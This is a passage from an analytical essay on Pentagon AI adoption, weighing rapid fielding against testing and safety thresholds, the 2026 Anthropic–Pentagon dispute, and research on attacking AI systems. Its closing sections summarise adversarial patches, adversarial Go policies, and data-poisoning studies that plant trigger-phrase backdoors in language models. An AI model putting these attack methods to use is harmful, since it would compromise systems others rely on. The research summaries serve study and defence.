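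The Pentagon has tried to reproduce these conditions in peacetime. Its Drone Dominance Program simulates wartime pressure on companies to cut costs, deliver fast and keep upgrading, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The winners of the first phase could receive up to $150 million in contracts. Each drone could cost no more than $5,000, so the full amount would buy at least 30,000. After a second competition, or "Gauntlet", in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winning companies, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. A month later it presented a new unit, Task Force Easy, which aims for "adaptation dominance" in drone technology, Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*.

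The Pentagon compares drones in the Gauntlets before buying them. This is a quick form of testing before fielding, and it suggests that the two camps disagree less about cheap drones than their slogans imply. But a competition cannot show how the winning drone would perform against an enemy who has studied it for a year.

### Whether frequent updates protect a system

Advocates also argue that fast updating is itself a defence, because an opponent has less time to exploit each version. Suppose the opponent needs s months to find a usable flaw in a new version, and the owner replaces each version after u months. If every update removes the flaw, the opponent can use it for a share of the time equal to

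1 − s/u, or zero if u is less than s.

If the opponent needs two months to find a weakness in each version and the owner updates once a year, the system is exposed 83% of the time. With an update every three months, the figure falls to 33%. With monthly updates it is zero, because each version is replaced before the opponent has finished searching.

The weak point is the assumption that every update removes the flaw. If a flaw has a probability r of surviving each update, it lasts for 1/(1 − r) versions on average. A flaw with a 50% chance of surviving each yearly update lasts two years on average. One with a 95% chance of surviving each monthly update lasts 20 months, only four months less, even though the owner updates twelve times as often. Lohn expected that one doctored photograph would fool many different classifiers, so some flaws probably survive from one version to the next. Updates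 can also introduce new flaws.

Still, this argument has persuaded some critics of the Pentagon. Kane and Chaudhry agree that "test now, deploy forever" no longer makes sense for generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. They conclude that the Pentagon needs more capacity to evaluate models repeatedly. Advocates of speed could accept this, since a developer who releases monthly updates needs to know whether each one has broken something.

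### The trade-off as a calculation

The choice between fielding now and testing first comes down to a comparison of expected costs. Let q be the chance that an opponent exploits a flaw that testing would have removed, and D the damage if that happens. Let L be the cost of each month without the system, and T the number of months that testing takes. Fielding now is better if

q × D < L × T.

Any unit will do as long as D and L are in the same one, such as lives. If L is 2 lives a month and testing takes 9 months, waiting costs 18 lives. If an exploited flaw would cost 200 lives, the break-even value of q is 18/200, or 9%. Below that it is better to field now, and above it to test first. The break-even point moves a long way when the other quantities change:

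| Situation | L | T | D | Field now if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 9 | 200 | 9% |
| Faster testing | 2 | 3 | 200 | 3% |
| Peacetime, when waiting costs less | 0.2 | 9 | 200 | 0.9% |
| One flaw disables a whole fleet | 2 | 9 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Heavy fighting with cheap drones | 10 | 9 | 50 | any value |

The last row resembles Ukraine, where waiting does so much harm, and each failure does such limited damage, that fielding the drones would be right even if an opponent were certain to exploit a flaw. In peacetime the same reasoning can favour testing. The second row shows that quicker testing strengthens the case for testing first, so those who want speed and those who want tests both have a reason to fund more testers.

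The inequality assumes that testing would find the flaw. If it would find only half of such flaws, testing is worth half as much and the break-even point in the original example doubles to 18%. The inequality also treats testing as all or nothing, when in reality testers tend to find the easiest flaws first. Suppose the chance of an exploited flaw starts at 20% and halves with every two months of testing, while L and D stay at 2 and 200:

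| Months of testing | Cost of waiting | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.5 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.25 | 21.25 |

Here it is best to test for about six months. On balance, the first two months of testing save 16 lives, while extending testing from eight months to ten loses almost three.

All of these numbers are made up, and nobody has measured q or D for a military AI system. The value of q depends on what opponents have found and kept secret. D depends on when they use it, since a flaw that blinds a fleet's drones matters far more on the first day of a war than during an exercise. L is also uncertain, but an army at war can count the losses that a missing tool might have prevented. An owner can learn something about q by hiring a red team to attack the system, and if the team breaks it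 in an afternoon, 9% is probably too low.

Hegseth's statement that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment implies that the inequality favours speed across the whole Pentagon. That can't be right for every system, because D ranges from a badly drafted memo to a false warning of a nuclear attack, and L varies almost as much. The statement is quite plausible for office chatbots and expendable drones, but a general order to hurry gives officials no way to distinguish these from systems whose failure would be disastrous.

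### When learning by use doesn't work

Learning by use requires failures that people can see and survive. A drone flying into a tree is that kind of failure. But if a model summarises a hundred intelligence reports and leaves out the important one, the officer who reads the summary cannot tell. Nobody reports the fault, so the developers don't know to fix it. And if a system causes a war by mistake, its developers may not get a chance to correct it.

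AI agents can fail in ways that are hard to see. The Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* cites a Pentagon source who said that staff had created more than 100,000 semi-autonomous agents within five weeks of getting a tool for building them. Nobody can watch that many closely. The US Army wants agents to defend its networks automatically, but in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), one of its officials worried that opponents would attack the agents themselves. The official said that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the Army's networks would leave it more exposed than before.

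Peacetime use also cannot expose a flaw that an opponent has found but is saving for a war. Ukraine is a poor guide because Russia is already fighting, while a country preparing for a possible war years from now has reason to wait before exploiting a flaw.

Fielding in stages helps with ordinary faults. If a navy first puts a new system on a tenth of its ships, it delays most of the benefit but learns about breakdowns, confusing displays and problems in bad weather before the rest of the fleet depends on the system. Staging also limits the damage if an opponent attacks early, but not if the opponent waits until every ship has the system.

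Incentives are also a problem. A Naval Postgraduate School newsletter (2026) summarises an argument that accelerated programmes often push risks into the future and create an "illusion of success". Leaders get credit for delivering quickly, while the failures and repair bills tend to arrive years later, when someone else is in charge. The argument is mainly about maintenance costs, but it applies at least as well to hidden flaws in AI.

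### What the strategy has delivered

Hegseth wanted first demonstrations of all seven pace-setting projects within six months, by July 2026. In August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Other evidence suggests this is true of only some of the projects.

In January, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted a Pentagon official on a Swarm Forge demonstration in Florida, where one operator commanded three types of armed FPV drone and struck inflatable tanks almost simultaneously. The Pentagon planned a larger event, Crucible 2, for 22 to 26 June with 25 companies, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. In September, Lockheed Martin (2026) said it had demonstrated its swarm software at the Swarm Forge Crucible in June, but it gave no results. The event therefore seems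 to have gone ahead on time.

GenAI.mil, another of the seven, had more than two million users in one week of September. A third, Agent Network, is supposed to scan intelligence and offer commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon launched it in June, but the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* mostly describes what the system will do. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding but reports no demonstration. For the remaining four projects, the Potomac Officers Club's August summary gives only their aims.

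The strategy has given a great many people access to chatbots and tested drones against some inflatable tanks. Neither result is much evidence of how the systems would cope with a determined opponent.

Removing checks also may not be the fastest way to get weapons that work. The audit office GAO found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. It suggested requiring mature technologies, which it thought could make rapid delivery possible. GAO was writing about weapons in general, and software is easier to change than a ship. But faults usually take less work to fix when engineers find them early, so some of the tests on Hegseth's list of blockers may save time.

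## The case for keeping general-purpose models out of high-stakes roles

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, doubt that testing could show whether today's general-purpose models are good enough to field. People who argue over whether to test before or after fielding usually assume that it could. Engineers have long had to show that safety-critical systems fail rarely enough for the jobs they do. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that general-purpose models should meet the same standard and fall far short of it. On this view, armed forces should not yet let such models pick targets or run command systems, even if they quickly adopt them for paperwork.

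### Where risk thresholds came from

Khlaaf and Myers West trace modern safety standards to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr distinguished *risk tolerance*, how much risk a society will accept, from a *risk threshold*, the level above which somebody must act to reduce the risk. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. The design target was stricter, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

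Starr also saw that total harm is an incomplete measure of risk. Most people would think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, though the total days are the same. Because no calculation can settle how much worse, Starr wanted engineers to measure risks and democratic institutions to decide which were acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now do both.

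Khlaaf and Myers West point out that the United States developed these methods during a nuclear arms race, and that Starr supported the bombing of Japan. This history shows that a country can keep strict thresholds while competing with a rival, but not which threshold suits a battlefield, where doing without a weapon can also kill people. They propose no figure for military AI. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on one, and would keep existing military standards in the meantime. They admit that reaching agreement could take years or decades.

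### How a threshold works

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) based on how often they may fail when needed. One such function is a valve that must shut when pressure gets too high. The figures in the first three columns below are from Khlaaf and Myers West. The last column shows roughly how many consecutive failure-free trials would give 95% confidence that a system meets the level's upper limit.

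| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk falls by a factor of | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 30,000 |

Suppose an automatic gun protects a base from drones, and a safety function must hold its fire when a friendly aircraft crosses its path. If that happens once a year, and the government will accept one friendly aircraft shot down every 5,000 years, the function may fail at most

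1 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02% of the time,

which puts it in SIL 3. Showing this by trials alone would take about 15,000 of them without a failure. A model that made the right decision 98% of the time would reach only SIL 1.

Engineers can't do this calculation without knowing what the system is for, because its use determines what counts as a failure, how often the dangerous situation arises and what the trials should look like. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. A general-purpose model has no single failure rate, because it may summarise reports well and identify aircraft badly. High scores on puzzles or exams are weak evidence of how well it will do either job.

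A developer can still give such a model a defined use, such as deciding whether the gun should hold its fire, and count its mistakes. But a reliable estimate of its failure rate is hard to get. The trials have to resemble combat, and Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that models can cope with situations unlike their training data. They overstate this when they say that neural networks cannot solve such tasks at all, but a model could solve many unfamiliar problems and still have an unknown failure rate in a war. A new version may also need another 15,000 trials, and the Pentagon wants to adopt new versions within 30 days of release.

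A SIL also describes only failures that happen by chance, like a valve that sticks. It puts no limit on the worst-case error when an opponent chooses the inputs.

These are reasons to delay using general-purpose models in high-stakes roles, not to exclude them permanently. The former intelligence official who wrote in The Cipher Brief also wants the Pentagon to approve models only for particular uses, but expects some would pass. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, and testers could settle some of it by choosing one use, setting a threshold and publishing the results.

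### What Khlaaf and Myers West mean by safety revisionism

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what it refers to. They give three main examples:

| Term | In safety engineering | In the AI industry, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or critical assets | Getting a model to follow human intentions, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
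| Safety case | Evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for one application in a defined environment | In Google DeepMind's safety framework, a source of targets for how robust a model should be; elsewhere, an argument that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Prompting a model for harmful answers, then adjusting its safeguards |

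The change to "safety case" matters most. In traditional practice, someone other than the developer sets the threshold, and the developer must show that the system meets it. A company that derives the threshold from its own safety case is choosing the standard it has to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West also worry that military officials who recognise the terms will assume they are backed by the usual evidence.

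They are right that these are different activities, but "revisionism" suggests a motive they don't establish, and they allow that some of the weakening may be inadvertent. Asking whether a model could help someone build a weapon is also worthwhile, but an air force can't learn from the answer how often the model will confuse an ambulance with a rocket launcher.

The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, took the industry's approach of looking at their general capabilities. The Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for rapid experiments. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

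### Why lower thresholds might weaken a country

Khlaaf and Myers West expect a country that lowers its thresholds to lose the advantage it hoped to gain. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Leaders field less dependable systems because they fear falling behind a rival, and those systems then fail or give the rival new ways to attack. Lower standards could also spread into civilian life, because military and civilian engineers borrow from each other's rules. A failure rate that regulators first tolerated in a targeting tool might later seem normal in software for a power station.

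Each step of the argument is plausible, but Khlaaf and Myers West give no example of a country that lost a military advantage in this way. Their main evidence from war is Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where they describe harm to civilians more than harm to Israel's military position. They also don't estimate what a country would lose by waiting, which for something like Ukraine's cheap drones could make a lower threshold the better choice. Their argument is much more convincing for command systems and critical infrastructure, where one failure can do great damage.

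### Weaknesses that come with commercial models

Armed forces that buy a commercial model also get whatever flaws its developer left in it. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that using general-purpose models in the military gives opponents new ways to attack both the military systems and the infrastructure connected to them. Much of the training data comes from public websites, where an opponent can plant material, and experiments have shown that this kind of poisoning is practical. The developer usually keeps the details of the data secret, so the buyer can't check it.

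Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker add that commercial models contain personal information about ordinary people that a hostile government could use for surveillance and targeting. They conclude that military AI and personal data may need to be insulated from commercial models altogether.

Training only on checked data would be practical for a system that recognises vehicles, since an army can collect and check its own pictures. It would be much harder for a language model, which owes a great deal of its ability to the quantity of public text it learned from. An army that trained a language model only on text it had checked would probably get a safer but less capable model. NSPM-11 instead tells agencies to adapt commercial and open-source models.

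Running a separate copy of the model for the government can stop the supplier or an outsider from changing it during an operation, but would not remove a backdoor that entered through the training data.

### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract dispute over the reliability of general-purpose models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans. Hegseth's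 AI strategy of January 2026 then required "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which select and attack targets with no person involved. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the models more reliable. He supported using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He also objected to mass surveillance, mainly on civil liberties grounds.

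Amodei gave no failure rate and did not say how reliable a model would have to be. By Khlaaf and Myers West's standard, his statement is expert judgement, not a demonstration. Still, a company that turns down uses of its own product has less reason than a competitor to exaggerate the product's faults.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding such things. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later compared AI to aircraft, saying of their makers, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to." In the interview, transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), Michael also said he had asked Anthropic about a hypersonic missile that left two minutes to respond. He said the company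 answered "call me", and acknowledged that Anthropic denies this.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the barred purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It also argued that existing laws and military policies covered Anthropic's concerns, as Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reported. If so, the dispute was much more about who had the right to decide than about any weapon the Pentagon was planning to build.

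Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. In a supporting memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and called the model a "black box". The next morning he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

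Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that the designation violated one of those laws. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a deployed model. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

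On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing.

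The judges were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, not whether Claude could safely control a weapon. Even so, the government's concession in California helps Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. If the danger is that nobody can see inside the model, buying a similar model from another company does not reduce it.

### Whether a company should set the limits

Michael's comparison with aircraft is somewhat persuasive. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander can't rely on a supplier who might refuse permission during an attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its rules.

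Aircraft makers tell customers how fast their aircraft can fly and how much they can carry. Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons resembles these limits but was stricter, because a pilot can exceed them in an emergency without breaking a contract. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Judge Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

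Khlaaf and Myers West would not want Anthropic to set the threshold either. They cite an article that Amodei co-wrote as an example of arms-race thinking and, like Starr, would leave the decision to democratic institutions. Their objection applies equally to a defence secretary who decides alone that the risk is acceptable.

Some members of Congress agree that the decision belongs to Congress. Axios reported in *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) that Senator Elissa Slotkin blamed the dispute on Congress's failure to set clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. Slotkin has since introduced a bill that would forbid lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation, and Senators Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed similar limits. As MeriTalk describes them, the bills restrict certain uses or require a human decision, but none sets an acceptable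 failure rate.

Companies are still negotiating limits one contract at a time. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks failed. It said the deal ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. OpenAI also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it could do so only after a violation had occurred, and only if it found out.

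### When the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person

Strict thresholds can also keep out a system that is safer than the person now doing the job. Suppose a tired gunner at the base would fire on one in ten of the friendly aircraft that cross the gun's path, and a model would fire on one in fifty. Both rates are far above the 0.02% limit. If the army rejects the model for that reason and keeps the gunner, it will shoot down a friendly aircraft about once every 10 years instead of once every 50.

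Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard for military AI. They say that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, and that makers of self-driving cars have used misleading comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable systems. These are good reasons to distrust comparisons of average performance, which also hide common-mode failures. But if a model would still do less harm than a human gunner after those failures are counted, the army has no good reason to prefer the gunner.

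Engineers can often avoid the choice, because the limit applies to the whole safety function and not to each part. Suppose the army adds a simple device that blocks the gun whenever it detects a friendly aircraft's identification signal, and the device fails 1% of the time. If its failures are independent of the model's, both fail 2% × 1% = 0.02% of the time, which meets the limit. If nobody knows the model's failure rate, cautious engineers would assume that the model contributes nothing to safety and require the device to meet the limit alone, so the army could use the model without relying on it for safety.

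### When the machine only advises

Many people see a large difference between a model that fires a weapon and one that advises the person who does. Amodei's list of acceptable uses depends on this distinction, because it includes operational planning, which can affect who dies but leaves the decision to a person.

Khlaaf and Myers West reply that errors build up when one system's output becomes another's input. A model might mistranslate an intercepted call, a second system might use the translation to identify a suspect, and a third might estimate how many civilians are nearby. They cite an Israeli algorithm that estimated civilian numbers from mobile phone data, although children often have no phone and adults may have switched theirs off. If a result depends on five steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it will be right only about 77% of the time. An officer who sees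 only the final recommendation may not notice that an earlier step went wrong.

The label "decision support" is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. It covers both a model that suggests spare parts for a lorry and the use of Claude to rank targets in Iran, which Kane and Chaudhry describe. The danger depends more on whether the person has the time and information to reject the advice. An officer with two minutes to review a list of a hundred targets mostly has to trust it, whereas an analyst with an hour and the original footage can check whether a vehicle is really a rocket launcher.

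## How easily an adversary can make AI systems fail

The arguments for testing, for speed and for strict thresholds all depend on how much effort it takes to find an attack and how often the attack succeeds outside a laboratory. Researchers have measured the effort in great detail, but they know much less about how often attacks succeed in the field, because few have attacked a real military system under realistic conditions.

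### Misleading a camera

An enemy can often change the objects a camera films, though it can rarely edit the pixels inside the camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign so that an image classifier would mistake it for a speed limit sign. The classifier made that mistake in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car.

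The rectangles had to work from many positions, which is harder than fooling a model on one photograph. Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom and colleagues set out a general method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). The usual attack looks for the change δ that does the most harm to a single image. Theirs looks for the change that does the most harm on average across a set T of views:

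max over δ of E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ], with t drawn from T.

Each t is one way the object might appear, such as turned by 30 degrees, farther away or in dimmer light. Researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern calculated this way, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of their photographs. A pattern that must work from more views usually has to be stronger, so people may notice it.

Attacks also weaken outside the conditions they were designed for. When Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai and colleagues photographed altered stop signs from various distances and angles in 2017, their network read most of the pictures correctly. Geometry explains part of this. A mark of width w at distance d spans about F × w / d pixels, where F depends on the lens and sensor. With F = 1,000, a sticker 10 centimetres wide spans 10 pixels at 10 metres but only 1 pixel at 100 metres. A drone a kilometre away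 without a zoom lens would need a mark 10 metres wide to get 10 pixels. A slanted view narrows the mark further, by half at 60 degrees from straight on.

Rain, haze and mud blur fine patterns. Bad weather could therefore defeat the enemy's sticker, but it could also stop the model from recognising the vehicle. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, lists heavy rain and fog among the things that can distort an AI system's results without any enemy action.

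*Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways* (Laskov, 2026) describes a recent survey of attacks on cars' vision systems. In one attack, a flashlight makes the system read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h without leaving a mark on the sign. In another, a print on a T-shirt hides the person wearing it from the system.

Defences have improved since 2018, mostly because developers now train models on attacked images. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that their best model got about 74% of attacked images right on a standard set of small photographs. They put human performance at around 90%. Those tests covered only changes too small to notice, but an adversary who paints a lorry or builds a decoy can make much larger ones.

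### Why one attack can work on several models

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation for why attacks prepared on one model often work on others. Photographs contain faint patterns that people ignore but that help to tell a cat from a dog. Training rewards models for using any pattern that improves their scores, and an attacker can alter the faint ones without changing what a person sees.

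To check this, the researchers altered pictures of dogs until a model classified them as cats, labelled them "cat", and did the same with other pairs of categories. They then trained a new model only on these apparently mislabelled pictures. This model classified many ordinary photographs correctly, so the faint patterns must have carried real information.

Models from different developers will tend to rely on the same faint patterns if they are trained on similar pictures, which limits how much an armed force gains by buying from several suppliers.

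### What GARD and SABER have tested

Many early defences failed under serious attack. In 2018 Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences for image models and got past six completely and a seventh partly. Many of the defences had only made the standard attacks harder to compute. The next year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception).

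GARD developed ways to evaluate attacks on vision and autonomy systems, according to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence software. GARD's researchers also released software so that others could test new defences against the same attacks.

DARPA's later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to move this work from the laboratory to vehicles and drones. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that in most demonstrations researchers had complete control of the data and could see inside the model, so the results may not reflect real operations. According to DARPA's programme summary, *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". This lack of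 evidence is consistent with the doubts of Zhang and colleagues at RAND about whether such attacks are feasible, but DARPA treats it as a reason to test.

SABER's red team will attack ground and aerial systems that the armed forces could field within one to three years. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the plan, which starts with four months of preparation and nine months of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles. The team then repeats the exercises with drones and writes up its findings. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that it wanted a toolkit others could use for later assessments.

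SABER does not appear to have published any results yet, and its contracts are recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the programme's 24 months began in February 2026, the drone exercises would start around March 2027, more than a year after Hegseth's order to field AI quickly took effect.

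### Beating a superhuman Go program

A system can be much better than any person on average and still lose to an opponent who has studied it. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this for the board game Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022–23). KataGo, the program they attacked, plays far better than the best humans. It learned by playing against itself, so its training consisted mostly of games between strong players.

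The researchers took a fixed copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program played the copy repeatedly, and training reinforced whatever led to a win. It first won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while a few stray stones still kept KataGo from scoring some of its territory under the rules used for computer Go. Go players objected that this was a technicality.

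The researchers then trained an attacker that won without it. This attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the stones as safe until it is too late to save them. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacking program plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The program itself won only about one game in twenty against two other superhuman programs it had never played.

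Attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They trained KataGo on positions containing the trap, repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it, and tried a different type of neural network. Some of these versions could cope with the original attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, which won roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of its games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

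Go should be one of the easier places to fix such a weakness, because its rules never change and developers can generate as many games as they like, neither of which is true of combat. But the researchers also had an easier job than an enemy would, because they could play against a fixed copy of the system without limit. To do the same with a drone, an enemy would need a copy of its control software and a good simulator, and an operator who noticed the drone behaving oddly could take over. Once found, though, a trick like the ring takes very little effort to use, so an enemy could save it for a crisis.

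### Poisoned training data

An opponent can also attack a model before it is built, by planting documents in its training data. Many people assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

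Researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They added documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish when given the phrase, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so it should have needed about 5,000 documents if the attack depended on their share of the text. For that model, 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text.

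Leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters and go through a lot of further training, which might weaken a backdoor. Gibberish is also easy to teach and not very useful to an enemy. A backdoor that made a model misreport one country's ships might need many more documents, or might not work. Souly's team also put its documents directly into the training data, whereas an enemy would have to get them past the developer's filters. The study does show that a larger training set is not a defence in itself, at least up to the sizes tested.

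Testers would struggle to find such a backdoor afterwards. If the trigger were any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, they would have 125 trillion possibilities to try, which would take about four years at a million a second. With four words, it would take roughly 200,000 years. The National Academies call testing every possible trigger intractable. They recommend restricting access to the data and monitoring the system in use, and having testers simulate a backdoor to check that the monitoring detects it. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government send red teams to attack AI companies, but it leaves open how a team could test for poisoning in the main stage of training.

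Checking training data beforehand can also fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model further trained on these lists alone still answered everything in English. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

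In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It mostly attaches German to the number task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

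L = 1 / [1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m)],

where n is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples alone, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, close to the 72% in the experiment. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

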